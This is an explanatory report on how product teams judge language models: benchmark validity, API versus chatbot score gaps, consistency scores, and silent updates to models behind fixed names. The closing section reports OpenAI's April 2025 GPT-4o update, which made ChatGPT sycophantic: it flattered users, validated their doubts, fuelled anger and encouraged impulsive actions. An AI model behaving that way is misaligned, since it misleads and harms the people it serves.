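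Academic researchers were more willing to treat a higher score as success in itself. A researcher wants to know whether a new method beats the old one, while a product team wants to know whether the result is good enough. One engineer compared a benchmark score to body weight, which is useful for tracking one person from week to week but not much help in judging which of two people is healthier.

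The practitioners van der Maden and colleagues interviewed in 2025 worked in much the same way. One used the rankings on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, to narrow his search. Nobody ran a comprehensive set of public benchmarks on a finished product, and one engineer called them "bordering on useless" for his purposes. Twelve of the 19 started with informal trials they called "vibe checks", and 17 collected feedback from users. A data scientist who built tools for the police tried some prompts by hand, generated many more answers with different models and settings, and gave users a spreadsheet of the results to rate.

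When teams tested a product on the real task, they often found that it performed badly but couldn't tell whether the prompt, the search for background documents or the model was the cause. This difficulty gives the paper its title. A description of what the model can do on its own can help locate the fault. If the model reads an invoice correctly when an engineer gives it the page directly, the problem is probably elsewhere in the product.

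In Amsterdam, Samson and colleagues interviewed 18 city employees, including data scientists and policymakers, and found that even the technical staff struggled to connect a model's score with their own use. Some said that raw scores would tempt them to pick the top model, even if another would work equally well and suit the city's other aims better. The researchers therefore published an overview of more than 30 models, with simple ratings for qualities such as factuality and honesty alongside energy use and cost. These ratings are easier to read and make the trade-offs visible, but an official still can't tell from a four out of five whether a model can draft a letter about parking permits.

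All three groups of interviewees were small, and the first two studies recruited partly through professional networks. The agreement among the groups is still good evidence that teams need to test a model on their own task before committing, however the idea started. This is a reason to write requirements before committing, because a team can't tell whether a model has passed until it has decided what counts as passing.

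### Designing for the next model

Several product leads at AI companies say that teams should plan for abilities that models don't have yet. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, says in Versolexis' *Inside Claude Code with its creator Boris Cherny* that Anthropic builds for "the model six months from now". He advises founders to do the same and look for things that current models do badly, because he expects models to get good at them. Lenny Distilled, a collection of podcast quotations, includes similar advice from Kevin Weil, who was then OpenAI's chief product officer. If a product sits right at the edge of what models can do, he says, "keep going because you're doing something right".

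Building a product takes months, so a team that designs for today's limits may finish just as those limits disappear. In Anthropic's *Building for the model that doesn't exist yet*, Rahul Sengottuvelu, technology chief at the financial software company Ramp, says that his teams try to build for what will be available in three to six months. They had repeatedly written extra software to make up for a model's weaknesses, then removed it when a better model made it unnecessary. His colleague Austin Ray adds that such software soon slows a team down.

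*Cat Wu on AI Product* records two examples Wu has given from Claude Code. When early models had to change 20 places in a program, they would stop after five, so the team added a to-do list to make them finish. Models from Opus 4 onwards finished without a forced reminder. The team also tried several times to build an automatic code reviewer, but it wasn't reliable enough to release. With Opus 4.5 and 4.6, it became good enough that Anthropic's own engineers now require code to pass it. Because the team had already built prototypes, it could put in the new model and see straight away whether it was good enough.

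These are real successes, but they don't show how often the strategy works. People give interviews about prototypes that started working with a new model, but seldom about the ones they abandoned. AI companies also sell models, so they benefit when customers plan products that need stronger ones. Their staff can usually try a model before its release, while the invoice firm has to wait for the announcement. Some of the designers Liao and colleagues interviewed wanted to know about planned updates so that they could tell which limits were temporary.

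General progress also doesn't guarantee progress on a particular weakness, and it won't make an impossible task possible. Penn's interview covers the "jagged edge" of model abilities, meaning a model can be excellent at one task and poor at another that seems no harder. A new model might write much better code and still read a zero as the letter O. An update can also break something that used to work.

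The advocates also take current models into account. Sengottuvelu says that "we also need to make the product work today", since Ramp would otherwise have no business. Wu thinks designing for an extremely strong future model is easy, and that the hard part is getting the most out of the current one. Weil's advice, according to the notes in *Kevin Weil*, includes measuring reliability on the specific use, because a product that works 60% of the time needs a different design from one that works 95% or 99.5% of the time. A clerk has to check all 1,000 invoices if the invoice reader gets 60% of them right, but at 99.5% only five are wrong, and the firm might check only the large payments.

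Designing for the next model is therefore a good source of ideas, and it can justify taking a limited risk, such as spending a few weeks on a prototype or deciding not to build a workaround. But it does not justify promising a customer a feature by a certain date.

### Three versions of the invoice reader

Suppose the firm receives 1,000 invoices a month, and a clerk takes four minutes to type in each one. A team that starts from abilities would look for a use where moderate performance helps, and might let the model fill in a draft for the clerk to check. If checking takes one minute and correcting a faulty draft takes another five, the feature saves time if fewer than 60% of the drafts are faulty. At 30%, the average invoice takes two and a half minutes, and the firm saves 25 hours a month. This calculation assumes the clerk notices the errors. If she misses one faulty draft in ten, 30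 wrong invoices a month will get through.

A team that starts from the task would first ask what could go wrong, and would probably put a payment to the wrong account near the top of the list. It might then realise that the firm already has its regular suppliers' account numbers, so the software can look up the number by supplier and stop the payment if the invoice shows a different one. The model's trouble with long account numbers, which Berghaus and colleagues measured, then matters much less. The team might also find that some large suppliers can send invoices as structured data, which need no AI.

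A team that designs for the next model would build the whole process, from incoming email to payment, and run it in the background while the clerk keeps typing. Ramp did something similar when it ran testing software written by Anthropic's Fable model alongside the existing version for a few weeks to compare them. The clerk's employer could compare the model's entries with the clerk's every month and switch over when the model's error rate is low enough.

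| Decision | Starting from abilities | Starting from the task | Designing for the next model |
|---|---|---|---|
| First release | Drafts for a clerk to check | Automatic entry for regular suppliers, if the model passes the tests | None until a model is good enough |
| Bank account number | Model reads it, clerk checks it | Software looks it up in the firm's records | Model reads it |
| Long telephone bills | Clerk types them in | Software splits them into short parts | Clerk types them in until a model can read them whole |
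| Reason to try a new model | Fewer corrections for the clerk | A requirement that the current model fails | A chance to launch, or to remove a workaround |

Most of these plans are compatible. The firm could release the drafts now, look up account numbers in its records, and run the fully automatic version in the background. It would still have to decide whether to use software to split the telephone bills. Zhang and colleagues found that accuracy fell steeply on documents of more than fifty pages, so splitting the bills might help a lot today but be useless after the next model release.

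Suppose this software takes 60 hours to build and saves 20 hours of typing a month. After three months, it has saved as much time as it took to build. The firm loses 20 hours overall if a model that can read the bills whole arrives after two months, and gains 180 hours if that model takes a year. The firm should build the splitter unless it has good evidence that the next model will handle long bills within three months.

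## Do benchmark scores predict how a deployed product behaves?

Nobody has tested the invoice firm's invoice reader yet, so the firm cannot look up how often it will fail. It can instead reason from models' scores on public benchmarks. The firm first infers from a score that a model has some ability, such as reading documents, and then infers that its own product will have that ability too, although the benchmark run used different prompts, settings and software.

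### From a score to an ability

A benchmark has construct validity to the degree that it measures the ability in its name. The term comes from psychology, where researchers use imperfect questionnaires to measure things they can't observe directly, such as personality traits. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, points out that users care whether a system can do mathematics, because that determines whether it can file their taxes, and don't really care how it does on a particular mathematics benchmark. Predictive validity is easier to check. A benchmark has it if its scores predict how models do on something else that researchers measure separately.

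A benchmark can predict how a product behaves without measuring the ability it is meant to measure. If every invoice in a test allows 30 days to pay, a model that ignores the printed due date can still get full marks, so the test has poor construct validity. But its score would predict the results well for a firm whose suppliers all give 30 days.

Many benchmarks come with no evidence that their scores predict how a deployed product behaves. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) cites Bean and colleagues' review of 445 benchmarks. Only 53.4% offered any evidence of construct validity, meaning that they measure what they claim to measure, and only 16% gave uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing models.

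Coding benchmarks usually count a program as correct if it passes a set of tests, so the score doesn't measure security unless the tests check for it. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) cites research in which nearly 40% of the solutions from high-scoring code generators had security vulnerabilities. This is one of more than two dozen cases in the paper of systems that did well on tests and badly in use. Mondal and Bhardwaj chose the cases to illustrate the problem, so the collection can't show how common it is.

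A score can also be misleading about the ability it does cover. A model may have seen the test questions, or close copies of them, during training and may be recalling the answers. This contamination seems to distort the level of scores more than the order of models. Zhu reports that removing the benchmarks flagged for contamination from an AI price index built from benchmark scores hardly changed the ranking of models (the correlation between the two rankings was 0.998) but moved the index by 0.49 log points a year, or a factor of about 1.6. If that holds more widely, contamination matters more to a firm that needs an error rate than to one that only wants to know which model is better.

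Small changes of wording also affect scores. Kearns cites several studies in which paraphrasing a question, or changing the names in an arithmetic problem, shifted scores drastically. Current models still have this weakness. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models groups of four closely related questions. In one group of spatial puzzles, 15 of the models failed the same puzzle, with 78 wrong answers in 108 attempts. The other three puzzles produced only 11 failures between them. A benchmark that happened to contain only the difficult puzzle would make nearly all of these models look incapable of a task they can usually do.

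### One general ability or several?

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Factor analysis, a statistical method, looks for a few hidden quantities, called factors, that could explain this pattern. If a "reasoning" benchmark and a "knowledge" benchmark both depend on the same factor, their scores don't support treating reasoning and knowledge as separate abilities, despite the benchmarks' names.

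Kearns analysed the scores of 4,395 models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, which includes counting objects, spotting sarcasm and checking formal arguments. The average correlation between the models' rankings on two tasks was 0.64, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. A standard factor analysis found one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variation that the tasks shared. Earlier researchers had interpreted a similar factor as a general ability. Kearns argues that the factor mainly reflects model size, because it rose with the number of parameters. After he removed the effect of size from the scores, the average correlation fell to 0.48.

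His alternative assumes that size affects several capabilities, which then affect the scores, and that each score contains measurement error. It produced three main factors instead of one. The first related to simple tasks such as counting, the second to reasoning and shades of meaning, and the third to keeping track of something over many steps. To test the approach, Kearns left out one task at a time and predicted its highest scores from the rest of the data. The average squared error was 1.156, against 1.473 for an existing method and 3.561 for predictions from size alone. The improvement over the existing method wasn't statistically significant, so the three factors may not predict any better, though they are easier to interpret.

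Zhu applied similar methods to models that companies are more likely to buy, using data from the Artificial Analysis leaderboard on 6 July 2026. The data covered twelve benchmarks and 421 configurations, each a model at one reasoning setting. Four of the benchmarks were "economic", meaning they imitate paid work or tasks with several steps and tools. Only 96 configurations had scores on all twelve, and the main results come from these. Zhu fixed the hypotheses and thresholds before the analysis and reported the two that failed.

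A structural test found that the economic benchmarks had no factor of their own. A single factor again dominated, accounting for 74.5% of the shared variation, and it followed the models' release dates fairly closely. A predictive test then estimated each economic benchmark's scores from the other eleven. A plain average of the other scores explained 77% of the variance, and a version with three factors explained 81%. This gain was small but statistically clear with the linear methods that fitted best, but the three-factor version did worse than the average with methods based on decision trees. The three factors also improved predictions of the eight other benchmarks. Zhu concludes that there is good reason to show the benchmarks separately on leaderboards, even though the economic ones don't measure a distinct economic ability.

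The 77% figure is encouraging for a buyer but a little misleading, because part of it reflects the difference between old and new models, which a buyer can usually see without a leaderboard. Zhu therefore recommends comparing models released at about the same time. The typical prediction error was also almost half a standard deviation, which is easily enough to put two similar models in the wrong order. The analysis also used benchmarks only to predict other benchmarks. An economic benchmark resembles office work more than a physics exam does, but it doesn't directly measure how a product performs at work.

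### Predicting other tasks

Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, gave 23 open-weight models four well-known tests of common sense, then eight tasks from outside the usual leaderboards that appear to require it. These tasks included recognizing that a character has a false belief, following the physical consequences of actions, and classifying sarcasm. The researchers also included three tests of other kinds of knowledge, to see whether the commonsense scores provided information beyond a general impression of a model's quality.

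The commonsense scores best predicted accuracy on false beliefs and physical consequences. A formula based on these scores, fitted to five families of models and applied to a sixth, explained 48% of the variance in accuracy on false beliefs and 45% on physical consequences. For sarcasm and another task about social and emotional inference, the formula did worse than guessing the average. A buyer who used one of these benchmarks to find the three best models for a task would on average have found about one of them, and models moved six places between the benchmark ranking and the task ranking.

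The benchmarks' names also did little to indicate which tasks their scores would predict. Overall, tests of social and physical reasoning correlated more weakly with tasks of the same kind than with tasks of the other kind.

Gevers and Daelemans also tested versions of all four benchmarks that other researchers had repaired by paraphrasing questions or removing faulty ones. The repaired versions predicted no better than the originals. In the clearest case, WinoGrande scores had a correlation of 0.88 with performance on false beliefs, but scores on its paraphrased version had a correlation of only 0.35. Repairing a benchmark may improve its questions without making its scores more useful for choosing a model.

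One of the study's eight tasks had only 31 examples, and the models were fairly small and mostly old by current standards. The researchers also compared the probabilities that models gave to fixed answers, whereas products depend on what a model writes. The exact figures may not apply to the strongest models of late 2026. Still, the results are a good reason not to assume that a model with a high benchmark score will do well at work that sounds similar to the benchmark's title.

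There is less evidence about agents, which carry out tasks in several steps with tools. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) discusses a competition on industrial maintenance with 149 teams, some of which also went through a hidden evaluation. In the planning part, the public and hidden rankings of 20 teams had a correlation of 0.69, but the average score was 11.3 points lower on the hidden tasks. The public scores were therefore a reasonable guide to which systems were better, but overstated how good they were. The execution part is less informative. The correlation there was −0.13, but it comes from only 13 teams, and the true value could plausibly be anywhere from −0.64 to 0.45.

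### Could one number replace them all?

Since so many scores move together, one might look for a single measure of capability that doesn't depend on exam questions. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed one in November 2026. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that AI developers mostly harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a model to predict a very large amount of data. On this view, the best way to follow progress is to measure how well models predict.

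Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen before. As the model reads, it gives a probability to every possible next word fragment. If p is the probability it gave to the fragment that came next, the loss is the average of −log p over the text, and the perplexity is e raised to the loss. Lower is better for both. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI measures the loss on internal code that it keeps out of training. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and had fallen to about 0.76 when the company's models began to solve open problems in mathematics. With natural logarithms, this means that the typical probability of the correct fragment rose from 37% to 47%.

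For safety, Pachocki wants companies to agree on limits for loss and not cross them until they are better able to understand and monitor their models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which also publishes Anthropic's own figures. He calls loss an excellent research tool that can, for instance, forecast how strong a model will be after the first stage of training. But he objects that it misses much of what makes models capable and that companies could easily game it. Loss depends only on the first stage of training, and Kaplan argues that limiting it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model is rewarded for good outputs and learns to solve science problems, write code and be a helpful assistant.

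In Kaplan's figures, GPT-4o and o1, two older OpenAI models, had almost the same loss, about 0.904. The Rupture Brief reports that GPT-4o scores 127 and o1 scores 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index. The difference arose after the first stage of training, so the loss could not reflect it. Kaplan also notes that each company measures loss on its own code, so OpenAI's figures can't be compared with Anthropic's.

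Perplexity doesn't capture all of the improvement in open-weight models. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov compared models with the same underlying perplexity but different release dates. Their scores on a combined index of benchmarks still rose 52% as fast as those of the best open-weight models (plausible range 35% to 75%). Ivanov isn't sure that this applies to closed models. If it does, about half of the progress would continue even if perplexity stopped improving.

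The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the proposal more modestly in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, calling perplexity a good candidate for one tracking measure among others. That seems right for following the industry as a whole, but perplexity doesn't help a product team much, because companies measure it before the training that teaches a model to follow instructions. The invoice firm needs a model that returns the fields it asks for.

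### From the test setup to the product

Even a valid score describes a model in one setup, and the harness, meaning the software around the model, can make a large difference. ARC-AGI-3 tests reasoning in unfamiliar interactive puzzles. In November 2026 ARC Prize, the organisation behind it, verified a score of 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. The same model scored 70.3% on the standard setup. Both figures are correct, but the higher one shows what the model can do with a suitable harness, so the lower one is fairer for comparing it with models that had no such help. A team that quotes the 100% should check whether it intends to do similar work on its own harness.

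How people access a model can affect its answers, even when the question is exactly the same. Most researchers test models through an API because it is quick and easy to automate, while hundreds of millions of people use the same models through a chatbot website. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues at Stanford (2026) tested whether API results carry over to chatbot websites. They compared two versions of ChatGPT, three of Claude and two of Gemini.

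They first had to match each chatbot with a model in the API, using the providers' documentation, the model names on the websites and public release information. For example, they matched "GPT 5.4 Thinking" on the ChatGPT website with an API snapshot dated 5 March 2026, and "GPT 5.3 Instant" with an alias ending in "chat-latest". The two Gemini systems corresponded to one API model at a low and a high thinking level.

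The questions came from nine benchmarks. Six test general knowledge and reasoning. For these, the team used a reduced set of 858 questions instead of the original 28,659 because chatbot websites are slow to test. The other three test social bias, sycophancy (here, taking the user's side in a moral dispute whichever way the story is told) and factual knowledge across many fields. The team asked every question five times on each surface between March and May 2026.

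To make the comparison fair, the researchers created new accounts, switched off memory and personalisation, and opened a new chat for every question. They disabled web search and other tools in ChatGPT and Claude. Gemini had no such switch, so they added an instruction not to search. They sent each question to the website and the API within seconds, so that an update in between could not explain a difference. They graded both sets of answers with the same software. In a manual check of 1,280 graded answers, people agreed with the software 98.7% of the time.

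On average, accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher through the API than on the website. All seven systems did worse on the website, by between 1.9 points (Gemini 3 Flash Thinking) and 4.6 points (GPT 5.4 Thinking). The average difference between GPT 5.3 and GPT 5.4 through the API was 4.5 points, so using the website could lower accuracy about as much as going back a version.

The differences on some tests were much larger than the averages. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 28.4 points better on the sycophancy test through the API than on the website, and GPT 5.4 Thinking scored 19 points better on WinoGrande. A few systems did better on the website on particular tests. On the test of social bias, GPT 5.4 Thinking beat GPT 5.3 Instant through the API, by 92.8% to 91.5%, but lost to it on the website, by 90.8% to 93.9%. Across the nine benchmarks, the correlation between the API and website rankings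 averaged only 0.52.

The chatbots were also less consistent. Wang and colleagues measured test-retest agreement, the chance that two runs on the same question are both right or both wrong. It was 96.9% through the API and 94.8% on the websites. GPT 5.4 Thinking had the largest gap, with 96.5% through the API and 90.9% on the website.

The websites may behave differently because they add a system prompt or use different settings. When publicly circulating system prompts were added to the API requests for five of the systems, test-retest agreement fell from 97.2% to 95.4%, close to the level of the websites. But the average absolute gap in accuracy barely changed, from 6.5 to 6.4 points. In smaller experiments with four models on two benchmarks, changing the randomness of the answers had no significant effect on accuracy, and changing the amount of reasoning had a modest effect in only one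 case. The system prompt experiment shows that outside researchers cannot currently reproduce a chatbot by adjusting an API, but it does not rule out the real system prompts as a cause, because the public copies may have been incomplete or out of date.

The audit's main limit is that nobody outside the companies can confirm that the website and the API used the same snapshot. If a provider runs a slightly different model on its website, part of the gap comes from the model and not from the software around it. This matters a great deal for explaining the gap but less for predicting what ChatGPT will do, since the published API score would be a poor guide either way. The audit also covered only one subscription plan per provider and used short exam questions, which are unlike most conversations.

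The invoice firm's product will call an API, so API scores were produced under conditions somewhat closer to its own than to a chatbot's. If the bookkeeper tries a few invoices on the ChatGPT website before the firm decides, she is testing a different system from the one the firm will run. The firm's own software adds further differences, and their effect can be much larger than 3.4 points. When Berghaus and colleagues converted scanned invoices to text first, accuracy fell by almost 29 points.

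### Right once or right every time

Most published scores give the chance that a single answer is correct. But a product handles similar inputs repeatedly, and a model may get an input right one day and wrong the next. Kelly and colleagues designed Humanity's First Exam to measure this consistency. It has 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four, each with an original and three variants that need the same skill.

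Each model answered every question six times, without tools or a system prompt. The researchers calculated the chance that four answers to each of the four questions in a family, sixteen answers in all, would be correct. For a single question with c correct answers out of six, the chance that four answers drawn at random are all correct is C(c,4)/C(6,4), where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. A model with five correct answers out of six has an accuracy of 83% on that question, but the chance that all four drawn answers are correct is 5/15, or 33%. The score for the family is the product of the chances for its four questions.

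| Model | One answer correct | All sixteen correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 differ by 6.6 points on single answers and by 29.4 points on the stricter measure, which requires all sixteen attempts at a question to be correct. The gap widens partly because the chance of at least one error grows over sixteen attempts, but it also depends on how a model's errors are distributed. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were spread evenly at random, it would get all sixteen right only about 70% of the time. It does much better because it tends to fail the same few questions every time. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model always got wrong and half from questions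 that it got wrong only sometimes.

The firm can find a consistent failure by trying each supplier's layout once, and then send that supplier's invoices to the clerk. It may miss an occasional failure even if it tries the same invoice several times. Because the firm will normally read each invoice once, the accuracy of single answers on its own invoices is a better guide to its monthly error rate than the stricter score.

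The results also suggest that models may have trouble with scanned pages. Errors of visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and reading text in images was among the hardest categories for models, although it was among the easiest for people. Raising the reasoning effort of Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high increased its strict score from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and symbolic tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual ones. Paying for more reasoning may therefore do little to improve an invoice reader that misreads faint digits.

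These error rates are higher than a firm should expect on ordinary work, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model had failed during development. They partly offset this by testing mostly newer models than those used to select the questions. Individual human testers got 90.8% of the original questions right, so the clerk will also make mistakes.

### What benchmarks predict well

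Scores predict product behavior best when the differences between models are large. In the Stanford audit, the API and website rankings correlated at 0.96 on the test of factual knowledge, where scores ran from about 12% to 63%. On MMLU, an older test of general knowledge where all the systems scored between about 92% and 96%, the correlation was 0.11. A team can be fairly confident that a model 30 points ahead on a relevant test will also be better in its product, but a lead of one or two points is not worth paying for on a test where every model scores near the maximum.

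Combining benchmarks makes them more useful for tracking progress over time, because the flaws of any one test then matter less. The research organisation Epoch AI puts many benchmarks on a common scale and estimates that the best models improve each year by about as much as GPT-5 improved on GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that growth in the best score on an index of this kind accelerated by 90% in April 2024. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, instead measures the length of the tasks that models can complete, and its results show a 40% acceleration in October 2024. The two accelerations differ in size but happened at roughly the same time, which is some evidence that both measures are tracking a real change in what models can do.

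Teams also need benchmarks because they can't test everything themselves. Zhu's snapshot of a single leaderboard contained 548 configurations. Trying 200 invoices with each would take 109,600 runs, not counting the work of comparing prompts or checking answers. Teams can use public scores to cut the list to a handful for free. Independent testers such as Artificial Analysis run every model the same way, so the comparison doesn't depend on each company's choice of setup.

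The firm should shortlist models using the score closest to its task. On the mathematical and symbolic part of Humanity's First Exam, Gemini 4 Hydrogen beats GPT-6.1 Terra by 93.3% to 86.6% on the strict measure. On the visual part, GPT-6.1 Terra leads by 71.4% to 47.9%. The visual score is more relevant to scanned invoices, and the gap is wide enough to take seriously. If the firm keeps three models and runs 200 of its own invoices through each, it can find out which works best in its product with 600 runs.

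## How can a model change while its name stays the same?

The firm's 600 test runs show how three models performed on the day of the test. Suppose one of them was GPT-6 Luna, and the firm tested it on 23 September 2026, the day after its release. According to its *Changelog*, OpenAI fixed a bug on 25 September that had made GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Sol worse at understanding images. Both models kept their names, so the firm's code would have kept working, but the test results would have been out of date. OpenAI advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations.

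That change probably helped the invoice reader, but similar changes have made products worse. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) divide such changes into those to the model, to the system around it and to the surface through which people access it. They call a change silent if it affects users' results and the provider does not publicly tie it to a named version and date. OpenAI's fix was not silent in this sense, but a firm that didn't read the changelog would still have missed it.

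### What can change, and what pinning covers

A provider can replace a model's weights, most often through further training. On 31 July 2026, according to its *Change Log*, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a new version of its V4-Flash model under the same API name after repeating only the later stage of training. A provider could also use distillation, which trains a model, usually a smaller and cheaper one, on the outputs of a stronger one. It could then offer the smaller model under the old name.

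Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits. A model with 120 billion weights takes up 240 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 60 gigabytes at 4 bits, so it can run on fewer chips. Rounding the weights slightly alters the probabilities that the model gives to possible next words. This rarely matters when one word is much more likely than the others. But if the model is reading a faint scan of an invoice, and a 3 and an 8 are almost equally likely, it could change the amount the model reports.

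Pinning protects against all of this as long as the provider keeps the weights behind an identifier fixed. In *Model IDs and versioning*, Anthropic promises not to update the weights or configuration of an existing model ID, but explains that the request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic (the software that picks each word from the model's probabilities) can change under the same ID. If a previously stable model starts to behave differently, Anthropic considers an update to this infrastructure the most likely cause.

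The system prompt is the easiest part to change because it is only text. On 22 January 2026, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company changed the system prompt to make GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational in ChatGPT. The invoice firm writes its own system prompt for the API, so a change like this would not affect it. A change to the safety classifiers, which are separate programs that check requests and answers, could. A provider can make them stricter at any time, so a pinned model that accepted the firm's invoice for laboratory reagents in May could refuse it in June.

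Routing determines which model or server handles a request. In 2025, ChatGPT's router sent conversations that showed signs of acute distress to reasoning models. In October of that year, OpenAI trained GPT-5 Instant to handle these conversations equally well and began sending them to that model instead. From March 2026, paying users who reached their limit for GPT-5.4 Thinking got answers from GPT-5.4 mini, which they could not select from the menu.

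Providers also adjust how long a model reasons. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI shortened the thinking time for the Light and Standard settings of GPT-5.2 Thinking in ChatGPT because it had observed that users preferred faster responses. It also accidentally shortened the Extended setting, so users who chose that setting got less thinking under the same label until OpenAI restored it on 4 February.

Tools and context handling matter most for agents. On 30 October 2026 OpenAI changed how its Agents API condenses long conversations. The API now does this in the background by default, which may use more tokens. Developers can restore the old method with a setting, but only if they know the default has changed.

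| What the provider changes | Does pinning a snapshot protect the product? |
|---|---|
| Weights, by further training or distillation | Yes |
| Precision of the weights (quantization) | Yes, if the provider treats it as part of the snapshot |
| System prompt | No, but in an API product the developer normally writes it |
| Safety classifiers | No |
| Routing | It should prevent a switch to another model, but not to a faulty server |
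| Reasoning effort | No, but the developer can often set it in each request |
| The provider's tools and context handling | No, though the developer can fix some settings |
| Chatbot website or app | No, because users normally have no snapshot to pin |

The website and the API can also change at different times. DeepSeek's update of 31 July changed the API but left the existing models in its app and on its website. When OpenAI removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, existing conversations continued on GPT-5.3 or GPT-5.4. An employee who returned to an old GPT-5.1 conversation about invoices would therefore have got answers from a newer model.

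### Names that move

The API name deepseek-chat is an alias. Abraham and Bucknall counted ten documented releases under that name in nineteen months, from DeepSeek-V2-0517 in May 2024 to DeepSeek-V3.2 in December 2025. The gaps between releases ranged from one week, in September 2025, to about five months.

Many of these updates were large. The first raised the share of outputs in valid JSON from 78% to 85% on DeepSeek's internal tests, which would have helped a program that reads invoices. The March 2025 update raised the score on a mathematics competition from 39.6% to 59.4%, and also changed the model's writing style to match R1, DeepSeek's reasoning model. A product that relied on the old style would have suddenly changed its tone. In September 2024 DeepSeek merged its chat and programming models, so two names that had referred to different models now referred to the same one.

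On 24 April 2026 DeepSeek switched deepseek-chat again, this time to V4-Flash with thinking mode off, and announced that it would discontinue the name three months later. The replacement names look more specific, but the models behind them have changed too. In April deepseek-v4-flash referred to a preview version. On 31 July DeepSeek switched it to the official release, and since 10 September it has temporarily sent requests for that name to V4.1 Flash. A version number in a name therefore doesn't guarantee that the name refers to a fixed snapshot.

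OpenAI's alias chat-latest points to the model used in ChatGPT. OpenAI updated it to a new snapshot on 5 and 28 May, 24 June, 6 August and 7 October 2026. Until June, OpenAI's *Changelog* describes it as the latest Instant model, and from August as the latest model available to Plus and Pro subscribers, so the rule for choosing the model also changed. OpenAI recommends its numbered models for production use, but some of those names are aliases too. For example, gpt-5.6 points to gpt-5.6-sol, one of three models in the family.

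Google tells developers that its stable models "usually don't change" and that most products should use one. Its "latest" aliases switch to each new release, which may be experimental, after two weeks' notice by email. Two weeks is enough time to test a model on 200 invoices if the email reaches someone who understands it. But Tech Dev Notes (2026), which reproduces Google's changelog, shows that gemini-flash-latest moved to Gemini 3.5 Flash on 19 May 2026, the day Google released that version. Customers therefore could not have tested the released version under its own name during the notice period. By contrast, Google Cloud says its auto-updated aliases always point to the latest stable model.

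Anthropic's model names are easy to misread because the company changed its naming system. The name claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the most recent dated snapshot of that version, whereas claude-sonnet-4-6 is a fixed snapshot. Anthropic says it is a common misconception that the newer names are aliases. Abraham and Bucknall call claude-sonnet-4-6 an alias in one passage and describe names of its generation as fixed in another.

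Providers may also have a narrower idea of compatibility than their customers do. OpenAI's *Backward compatibility*, from an older version of its documentation, counts changes in model behaviour between snapshots as compatible with existing software. That is reasonable to an API engineer, since the request still has the right format and gets an answer, but a bookkeeper whose invoices now come back with the wrong dates would call it a breaking change.

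### The same model at different hosts

Many companies buy access to a model from a host, which runs other developers' models on its own servers. Large hosts include Amazon Bedrock, Microsoft's Azure and Google's Vertex AI, while smaller ones such as Together AI and Groq specialise in open-weight models. Abraham and Bucknall compared what several hosts disclose and found that filters, numerical precision and retirement dates can differ between hosts for models with the same name.

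Azure applies a content filter by default that OpenAI's own API does not have. A firm that moves its invoice reader from OpenAI's API to Azure might see new refusals with the same model and prompt. Together AI says it runs OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in MXFP4, a four-bit format. Groq offers the same weights but does not disclose their precision, so a customer cannot tell whether a difference in accuracy between the two hosts comes from rounding.

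A model's retirement date can differ by months between its developer and a host. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, but Bedrock listed it until 10 September, 143 days later. Cohere, a Canadian AI company, stopped offering one of its models in September 2025, while Bedrock planned to serve it until August 2026. Using a host can therefore give a firm more time, although the developer may no longer be testing the model the firm depends on.

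Replicate, another host, offers the strongest form of pinning that Abraham and Bucknall found. It identifies each deployment by a content hash, a short code computed from the files that changes if even one bit of them changes. A tester who records the code can later check that the host is serving exactly the same files. Replicate's system shows that such a check is technically possible, but none of the other providers and hosts they examined offers an equivalent.

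### ChatGPT's sycophantic update, April 2025

By the spring of 2025 OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT within a year. On Friday 25 April it finished rolling out an update that made the model sycophantic. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the problem to reinforcement learning, in which several signals determine how much each response is rewarded. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, along with fresher data and changes to the use of memory. Each change had looked beneficial alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that users' ratings probably made the sycophancy worse by favouring agreeable answers.

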